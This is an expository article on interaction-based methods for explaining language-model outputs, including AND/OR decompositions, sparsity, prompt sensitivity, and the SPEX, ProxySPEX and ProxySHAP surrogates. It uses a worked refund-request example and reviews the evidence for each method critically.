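*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both kinds. In one prompt, the words "strong" and "spatial" form an AND interaction that adds 0.87 to the log-odds of the next token being "variation". In another, "fly" and "airspace" form an OR interaction that lowers the log-odds of "rules" by 0.53 when either word is present.

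The choice of terms changes which parts seem to matter. If the whole refund score goes into the AND component, the result is the nine-term expansion above. If it all goes into the OR component, five terms are enough:

$$v = D + (A \lor B) - (C \lor D) - (A \lor B \lor D) + (A \lor B \lor C \lor D)$$

Each bracket is 1 if at least one of its sentences is in the prompt. Both formulas give the correct score for all 16 prompts. But A and B each have their own term only in the first formula, and D has its own term only in the second.

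This follows from where each formula starts. For a single part i, the AND term is v({i}) − v(∅), the rise in a retention test. The OR term is v(N) − v(N \ {i}), the drop in a removal test. An explanation built from AND terms therefore favours sufficient parts, and one built from OR terms favours necessary parts. (Fourier coefficients, a third way to rewrite the same scores, compare averages over all the prompts.)

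### The fitted split between AND and OR

No measurement determines how much of the score belongs to each component. Zhang's group sets

$$v_{\text{and}}(T) = 0.5\,v(T) + \gamma_T \qquad v_{\text{or}}(T) = 0.5\,v(T) - \gamma_T$$

and fits a separate number γ for every retained set T. The fit minimises the sum of the absolute sizes of all the interactions, on the principle that the simplest explanation is probably the most faithful.

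With ten parts, there are 1,024 scores and about twice as many interactions to explain them, so infinitely many combinations match the scores exactly. Chen and colleagues give the example of a small logical function of five variables, which can be decomposed into three AND terms and one OR term, or into six AND terms. Redundancy in the refund request is ambiguous in the same way, because "A or B" can be written as one OR term or as three AND terms, A + B − AB. Someone reading the AND version could think that the model responds to each report separately and then applies a penalty for having both.

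Preferring small interactions narrows the choice of split but doesn't fully determine it. Chen and colleagues fitted the split twice for the same sentence and model (BERT), using different starting values. Of the 100 strongest interactions of each type from each fit, only 21% were the same. Two investigators could therefore use the same prompts and model but report mostly different interactions.

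To remedy this, the team fits several models together. For each group of parts, the main penalty applies only to the model with the strongest interaction, so the other models can have the same interaction with little added penalty. This made the extracted interactions more alike across models, including between LLaMA and OPT-1.3B on a next-word task. But the method favors similar interactions, so the increase in similarity is partly a product of the method. The result shows that a shared description of the models exists, but another description might fit each of them just as well.

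An investigator can avoid the problem by using only AND terms or only OR terms, because the scores then determine every coefficient. Statements about particular prompts are safer still, because they are true whichever terms the investigator uses. An example is "With C and D in the prompt, the refund remains if either A or B is removed, but not if both are."

### How many interactions a response involves

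The main empirical claim behind this approach is sparsity, which means that only a few of the possible interactions have a sizeable effect. Ren and colleagues prove an upper limit on their number under three conditions:

- no interaction involves more than a certain number of parts;
- the average score of prompts with m parts never falls as m increases;
- this average doesn't drop too steeply as parts are removed.

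The second condition is much weaker than requiring v to be monotone. In the refund example, the average score is 0 with no sentences, 0.5 with one, 0.5 with two, 0.75 with three and 1 with four. The average never falls as the number of sentences increases, even though adding C to A takes the refund away. A model can therefore satisfy the condition and still have strong suppressors.

The team checked the condition on 1,000 sentences for each of three language models. They varied ten words per sentence, which gives 1,024 possible groups.

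| Model | Sentences that met the second condition | Average number of interactions in those sentences | Average number in the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 90% | 29 | 43 |
| LLaMA-7B | 85% | 51 | 80 |
| Aquila-7B | 87% | 30 | 66 |

Between 3% and 8% of the possible interactions passed the cutoff, including in sentences that the proof doesn't cover. Later papers from the group give a typical range of 50 to 150 interactions per input.

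These percentages can make a rule look simpler than it is. The refund request has nine nonzero dividends out of 16, which is not sparse. Adding six irrelevant sentences would leave the same nine out of 1,024, or under 1%, although the rule would be just as complicated. A list of 50 interactions among ten words is also hardly a short explanation for a reader.

Ren and colleagues also describe cases where sparsity fails. Random noise in the scores produces small interactions everywhere. A task such as deciding whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones produces many interactions, because the answer depends on every part at once.

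### Interactions when the formatting changes

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* tests whether a model's interactions persist after trivial changes to the prompt. It covers 50 open models and two sets of multiple-choice questions. The parts are the words of the question and its options, and the score is the log-odds of the correct answer. The surrounding text, such as "Answers:" and the option letters, has five versions that differ only in capitalization and punctuation. Each analysis uses one version throughout.

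One question asks which of four animals does not lay eggs. When the formatting changed, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" fell only from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

Across all questions where the new formatting changed the model's answer, about half of the important interactions switched sign, and only 3% to 7% kept both their sign and their approximate size. More surprisingly, most were also unstable when the answer stayed the same. In the individual cases the paper presents, 60% to 80% were unstable.

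The paper turns this into a sensitivity score, the average relative change in an interaction between two formats. The score ranges from 0 to 2, and an interaction that switches sign always counts as 2. The most stable model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 1.27, and the least stable, Mistral-7B-v0.3, scored 1.75. Even a score of 1.27 is equivalent to an interaction shrinking to less than a quarter of its size. Instruction-tuned models generally scored lower than base models, and larger models scored lower than smaller ones in the same series. Adding worked examples to the prompt also reduced the score.

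The paper concludes that a model can give a stable answer while its internal patterns are unstable. Some of that instability may instead come from the fit. The study fits the split between AND and OR terms separately for each format, and Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests that a second fit can change the interactions even when the prompt stays the same. Refitting the same format from new starting values would show how much of the instability comes from the fit.

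Second, small changes in the scores add up as sampling errors do. If a new format shifted every score by a small independent amount, the interaction between two words would typically change by twice that amount, an interaction among four words by four times, and one among ten words by 32 times. The study found that interactions among few words were the most stable and those among many words the least stable, but this accumulation would produce the same result even in a model that treats simple and complex patterns alike. Real shifts, however, are unlikely to be fully independent.

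Models with lower sensitivity scores also gave more consistent answers across formats, so the score isn't only an artefact. The results are a reason, when explaining a single response, to repeat the analysis with slightly different formatting and trust only the interactions that recur.

### Interactions shared between models

If two separately trained models rely on the same interactions, those interactions are less likely to be quirks of one model or one fit. Lou and colleagues looked for shared interactions in pairs drawn from 16 open models, the largest with about 14 billion parameters. They used 20 prompts from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia. In each prompt, they varied ten words and kept the rest fixed, which took 1,024 masked versions per model. They counted an interaction as shared if both models had it with the same sign.

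For each prompt, the models shared 2 to 22 interactions on average, while 58 to 78 appeared in only one of them. The shared interactions were stronger and usually involved fewer words. Among the more advanced models, such as Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B, shared interactions accounted for 61% to 77% of the score. The team suggests that advanced models may be converging on a common set of patterns.

A minority of the interactions accounts for most of the score because the percentage is calculated from net totals. The shared interactions and the others are added up separately, so positive and negative effects cancel within each total before the two are compared. Two models could disagree about many strong interactions and still get a high percentage if the disagreements cancelled out.

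The overlap is hard to judge without a baseline. At most 28% of a model's interactions were shared, close to the 21% that Chen and colleagues found between two fits of a single model. The studies count interactions differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but some of the apparent differences between models may come from the fitting. The models could also look more alike because the team explained a token that both ranked highly, which favours prompts where they agree. Two models that picked the same number of groups at random would also coincide more often on pairs than on groups of five, because ten words form only 45 pairs but 252 groups of five.

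Lou and colleagues treat the interactions that appear in only one model as noise, largely because their positive and negative effects cancel. They measure the cancellation by dividing the absolute value of the net total by the sum of the absolute effects, so a value near zero means almost complete cancellation. The nine AND terms of the refund rule have a net total of 1 and an absolute sum of 9, which gives 0.11. The five OR terms give 0.20. A rule with no noise would therefore look noisy by this measure, because exact expansions of logical rules contain many corrections for double counting.

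The same concern applies to *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, in which Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tracked interactions while fine-tuning five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They report that training removes many interactions within about 1,000 steps and then gradually adds new ones. They classify most of the removed and added interactions as noise because these interactions have effects that cancel, involve many words and rarely appear in a second model, but a complicated, genuine rule could have all three properties. Their claim that the later interactions reflect overfitting has better support, because these emerged as the gap between training and test losses widened, and that gap doesn't depend on how anyone decomposes the score.

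## Finding interactions in long prompts

If a prompt has four sentences, an investigator can run the model on every combination of them. A prompt with 100 parts has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. It also has about 79 million groups of up to five parts, any of which could interact. For prompts this long, researchers run the model on a few thousand versions with some parts removed and fit a surrogate, a simple function that predicts the score from the list of parts kept. Large interactions in the surrogate are candidates for interactions in the model.

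A few thousand scores can't determine 79 million unknowns unless nearly all of the unknowns are close to zero. The methods therefore assume that only a few interactions are large (sparsity) and that each of these involves only a handful of parts (low order).

### Fourier coefficients

The methods in this section describe interactions with Fourier coefficients. To calculate the coefficient of a group T, divide all the retained sets into those that contain an even number of the group's parts and those that contain an odd number. The coefficient is half the difference between their average scores:

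$$F(T) = \tfrac12\big(\text{average } v(S) \text{ for } |S\cap T| \text{ even} \;-\; \text{average } v(S) \text{ for } |S\cap T| \text{ odd}\big)$$

For a single part, the formula compares all the prompts without that part to all the prompts with it. Three of the eight refund prompts without A give REFUND, and six of the eight with A do. If a refund counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, A's coefficient is ½(3/8 − 6/8) = −3/16. The formula subtracts the refund rate with A from the rate without it, so a part that makes a refund more likely has a negative coefficient.

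The coefficient for a pair is a quarter of the pair's interaction, averaged over all contexts. C and D can form four contexts. The interaction between A and B is −1 in three of them and 0 in the other, so its average is −3/4 and the coefficient is −3/16.

Noise makes Harsanyi dividends unreliable for large groups. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses Fourier coefficients, each of which averages over all the sampled prompts whatever the size of the group. The paper reports that an earlier method based on dividends failed in practice because it amplified noise.

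The average mixes different contexts, which is the same drawback Shapley values have. All four refund sentences have coefficients of the same size, and only C's has the opposite sign.

### What pairs add to a surrogate

The variance of the score over all retained sets is the sum of the squared coefficients of all nonempty groups. This makes it easy to calculate how much a surrogate gains from each order of interaction. If the investigator keeps each refund sentence with probability one half, single-sentence terms explain 57% of the variance. Adding pairs raises this to 92%, and triples raise it to 98%.

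The gain from pairs is clearer for particular prompts. The table compares the actual REFUND rates with the predictions of the best surrogate of each kind.

| Prompt | Actual rate | Single-sentence terms | With pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 90% | 85% | 85% |
| Without A | 90% | 55% | 85% |
| Without D | 10% | 55% | 5% |
| Only A | 90% | 55% | 85% |
| Only D | 10% | 55% | 5% |

The single-sentence surrogate makes the same prediction for the last four prompts, so its predictions don't distinguish a necessary sentence from a sufficient one. A surrogate that includes sentence pairs classifies all five prompts correctly.

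### How SPEX finds the important groups

Calculating 79 million coefficients separately would take too long. SPEX (Spectral Explainer) instead chooses its removals so that the scores reveal which groups have large coefficients:

1. Pick eight random sets of parts and combine them in every possible way, which gives 2⁸ = 256 retained sets. Run the model on each.
2. Convert the 256 scores into 256 totals. Every group's coefficient goes into exactly one total. If few coefficients are large, many totals contain only one large coefficient.
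3. Repeat the 256 runs with some parts switched, so that the kept ones are removed and the removed ones kept. A coefficient changes sign if the switched parts include an odd number of its group's members. The pattern of sign changes over many such repeats identifies the group.
4. Do all of this for two more random selections. After identifying a coefficient, subtract it from every total it contributes to, which may expose another one.
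5. Add up the identified terms to form the surrogate.

Suppose one total contains only the coefficient of {C, D}. Switching C alone or D alone reverses its sign, and switching any other single part does not. For a prompt with 100 parts, switching one part at a time would take 100 repeats. SPEX needs 40 because it chooses which parts to switch using an error-correcting code, like those used in digital communications to recover messages from noisy signals. Kang and colleagues set the code to correct five errors. With the basic decoder, the size of the group plus the number of signs reversed by noise can't exceed five, so larger groups are harder to find.

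For 100 parts, this takes 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 altered prompts. The number grows slowly with length, reaching 43,008 for prompts with roughly 1,000 to 2,000 parts. The method isn't worth using on short prompts, since running every combination of 14 parts takes only 16,384.

### SPEX's accuracy on unseen removals

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three datasets. For 160 film reviews, the parts were words and the score was the logit for "positive" from DistilBERT, a small classifier from 2019. The other two datasets were DROP, which has questions about paragraphs, and HotpotQA, which has questions about several Wikipedia articles. The parts were words in DROP and sentences in HotpotQA. For 100 examples from each, the score measured how much probability Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct assigned to its original answer.

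For each prompt, the team made 10,000 new random removals and compared the surrogate's predictions with the model's scores. They report R², the share of the variance in the model's scores that the surrogate predicts. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average score.

| Dataset | Number of parts | Single-part terms only | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
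| Film reviews | 8–15 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 128–255 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

SPEX did better at every prompt length than a surrogate with only single-part terms, but it didn't always do better than one with all the pairs. On HotpotQA prompts with 32 to 63 sentences, the surrogate with all the pairs scored 0.59 and SPEX scored 0.57. An investigator who only wants pairs may not need SPEX even for 100 parts, which form only 5,050 groups of one or two. Kang and colleagues suggest fitting all the small groups directly when there aren't too many.

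These results support sparsity more strongly for short prompts than for long ones. On the longest reviews, SPEX used only 82 coefficients on average, but it left 29% of the variance unexplained. On DROP, it left between a third and a half unexplained. The unexplained variance might come from many small interactions or from a few involving many parts, and SPEX isn't designed to find either. Ren and colleagues found that few interactions among ten words are large, but that may not hold for a thousand words.

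The evidence that interactions are low order, meaning that each involves only a few parts of the prompt, is similar. Kang and colleagues report that the groups they found usually had fewer than five members, but their search favoured small groups.

### A double negative and a trolley problem

In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", one of the team's examples, methods that give each word a single score rate both "never" and "fails" as positive. SPEX reports the pair as an interaction, which is more informative because the positive meaning depends on the two words together. The sentence becomes negative when "never" is masked. "Never" cancels "fails" much as D cancels C in the refund request.

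In a longer example, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small chat model from 2024, a modified trolley problem. The trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, and pulling the lever could only strain the user's muscles. The model had to judge whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true. It wrongly answered "False" 92.1% of the time.

SHAP gave its most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a strong negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that these words led the model to answer the original problem instead of the altered one.

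*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a direct test of this explanation. Replacing "trolley" with a synonym such as "tram" barely changed the failure rate, but replacing all four words reduced it to near zero.

This shows that the wording of the four words together mattered more than the wording of "trolley". It doesn't establish a four-word interaction, because changing only "pulling" and "lever" might have had the same effect. Testing all 16 combinations of original words and synonyms would settle that.

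Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was also given the altered problem and answered correctly in 11.8% of 1,000 runs. SPEX's surrogate assigned negative effects to many words in the final sentence, which is about muscle strain. Consistent with those effects, removing the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%. Someone reading the prompt would probably have expected the sentence to help, because it gives a reason for the correct answer.

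### ProxySPEX's boosted trees

Tens of thousands of runs per prompt are expensive with a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number by assuming that interactions are also hierarchical, meaning that when a group has a large coefficient, its subgroups usually do too. The method has four steps:

1. Remove parts at random, keeping each with probability one half, and run the model on the resulting prompts.
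2. Fit boosted trees to the scores. These are small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors left by the previous ones. A tree makes a prediction by asking whether particular parts are present.
3. Calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients and keep the largest, typically about 200.
4. If it improves the predictions on held-out prompts, fit these coefficients again to the original scores.

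The third step requires no further runs of the model. Suppose a tree splits on part i and predicts L if the part is absent and R if it is present. The coefficient of the empty group is then (L + R)/2, and that of {i} is (L − R)/2. If L and R are themselves subtrees, the same formulas combine their coefficients for each group, and the second formula gives the coefficient of that group with i added.

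To check for hierarchy, the team took 20 inputs from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task and ran SPEX until R² exceeded 0.9. For each group with one of the largest coefficients, they removed one member at a time and checked whether the remaining subgroup also had one of the largest coefficients. On average, more than 80% of the subgroups did.

This figure may make interactions look more hierarchical than they are. Single parts pass almost automatically, because their only subgroup is the empty group, whose coefficient is the average score and usually large. If single parts made up half the list and all passed, an overall rate of 80% would mean only 60% for groups of two or more parts. A second measure is more convincing. Nearly all the large groups could be built up one part at a time with every intermediate group also on the list.

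The refund request is hierarchical in this sense, because its largest interactions are {A, B} and {C, D}, and all four sentences have large coefficients on their own. The variant in which C and D must be both present or both absent is not hierarchical, because {C, D} has the largest coefficient of any nonempty group but C and D each have a coefficient of zero. A boosted tree starts with the single split that most improves its predictions. Splitting on C or D alone doesn't improve them, so the tree may miss the pair. Simulations by Butler and colleagues confirm that boosted trees do badly when groups of five have large coefficients but none of their subgroups do.

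The experiments used film reviews and DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA prompts of 64 to 128 sentences, and images with captions. For a prompt with n parts, the team ran between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n altered versions, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 parts. On 1,000 unseen removals per prompt, ProxySPEX explained roughly 15% to 25% more than single-part terms did. In the sentiment and captioning comparisons, it matched SPEX with about a tenth of the runs.

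The paper's main text says the question-answering experiments used Llama models with 8 billion parameters, but its appendix names the 3-billion-parameter model from the SPEX study. All these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Interactions in current chat models may be less sparse or less hierarchical, especially if the models reason at length before answering.

### Comparing interactions with human labels

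HotpotQA includes human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question, which provide another check on SPEX. Kang and colleagues took the ten largest interactions for each question and calculated what share of the sentences in them were labelled. SPEX scored higher than two methods that list every group of up to three sentences. In one prompt with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was between exactly the three labelled sentences.

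Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, criticise this comparison. They propose five tiers of evidence for judging methods that explain AI models, from basic accuracy up to predictions confirmed by new experiments. They give SPEX partial credit on the second tier, checks against expert knowledge, because the labels list items without showing how they combine, while SPEX's output describes combinations. Yu also co-authored SPEX and ProxySPEX.

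If annotators labelled A, B and D as the reasons in the refund request, the pair {A, D} would get full marks and {C, D} only half, although the coefficient of {C, D} is three times as large. The pair {A, B} would also get full marks whether the method described the two sentences as redundant or as both needed. A good match with the labels is evidence that SPEX found relevant sentences, but not that it identified how the model combined them.

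Sanchez and Yu also conclude that SPEX doesn't address the third tier, which requires a meaning that different users can agree on, or the fifth, which requires confirmation by new experiments. But they considered only the HotpotQA results, and the synonym test on the trolley problem was at least a small experiment of the kind they ask for.

### What a good fit leaves untested

A surrogate can accurately predict the effects of random removals and still be wrong about necessity. If an investigator keeps each of 100 parts with probability one half, about 50 remain, with a standard deviation of 5. Among 10,000 such prompts, the fullest will usually keep no more than about 70 parts. The chance that a given prompt is missing exactly one part is about 8 in 10²⁹. Removal tests use only prompts missing one part, but the prompts used to fit the surrogate, and those usually used to test its accuracy,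 will almost certainly include none of these. The same is true of the prompts in retention tests, which keep only one part.

Suppose A, B and D are in a prompt of 100 sentences, and the shop takes ten sentences to explain the freeze. If any of the ten is missing, the model responds as if there were no freeze. D is necessary in the full prompt, but random removal leaves all ten freeze sentences in only one in 1,024 prompts. A surrogate that ignored both the freeze and the exemption would therefore explain 99.8% of the variance, but it would wrongly predict that the model would still grant the refund without D.

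Both teams did run one test closer to the full prompt. They used the surrogate to choose the few parts whose joint removal was predicted to change the score most, then masked those parts in the model's input. On long prompts, SPEX and ProxySPEX generally chose more influential parts than single-part methods did, although SPEX needed many runs. This supports using a surrogate to propose breaking sets, but it doesn't show that the surrogate's prediction is right for every part.

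### Sampling near the full and empty prompts

An investigator can fill these gaps by adding the full prompt, the empty prompt, the 100 prompts with one part missing and the 100 with only one part kept. These 202 prompts would make up only about 4% of a sample of 5,000, so the surrogate may fit them poorly unless they get extra weight. The investigator should also report the surrogate's errors on them separately.

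Another option is to make every number of retained parts equally likely. With 100 parts, one prompt in 101 is then missing exactly one part, and one in 101 contains only one. ProxySHAP, a follow-up that also fits boosted trees, samples this way (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026, *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*). SPEX is less flexible because its decoding relies on its own pattern of removals. Extra prompts can help only after decoding, when the investigator refits or tests the surrogate.

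Changing the sample also changes which prompts the surrogate predicts well. The version of SHAP that Kang and colleagues tested gives most weight to prompts with nearly everything or nearly nothing removed. On random removals from the longest reviews, its R² was −17.31, meaning its predictions were far worse than always guessing the average. They point out that Shapley values aren't meant to predict such prompts. An investigator should sample near the full prompt for claims of necessity, near the empty prompt for sufficiency, and across all sizes for robust sufficiency.

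ProxySHAP also addresses the problem that a surrogate's interactions may differ from the model's. It calculates the trees' interactions exactly, then uses the trees' errors on the sampled prompts to estimate a correction. Across 54 datasets, Thies and colleagues found that ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX. At least 32 of those datasets contain tables rather than text, and some of the models they explained were boosted trees, which may favour a tree-based method.

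The correction is least useful for long prompts, where it is most needed. Thies and colleagues recommend it for prompts with fewer than 30 parts, or when the number of sampled prompts is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹, where n is the number of parts and k is the largest order of interest. For 100 parts, nᵏ⁻¹ is 100 for pairs, 10,000 for triples and 100 million for groups of five. Even a perfect correction would give interactions averaged over many contexts, which may differ from the interaction in the full prompt.

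### Confirming an interaction on the model

Once a search has proposed a small group, the investigator can test it directly by running every combination of its members twice, once with the rest of the prompt kept and once with it removed. This takes eight prompts for a pair and 32 for a group of four. At 100 runs per prompt, a group of four takes 3,200 runs, about a tenth of the number of prompts SPEX needs for its search.

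For {C, D}, the results would be:

| Other sentences | Neither | Only C | Only D | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B kept | 90% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| A and B removed | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The first row shows that D cancels C in the full prompt. The second shows that neither sentence has any effect without a report of the lost parcel. The Fourier coefficient of 3/16 combines these two situations with others, so it doesn't show the pattern in either.

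As with the searches for sufficient sets, these runs should be new. The studies of SPEX and ProxySPEX also replaced removed words with an "unknown" token, so some interactions may appear only when half the words in a prompt are placeholders. Deleting the parts in the confirmation test instead of replacing them, where the wording allows it, would help rule this out.
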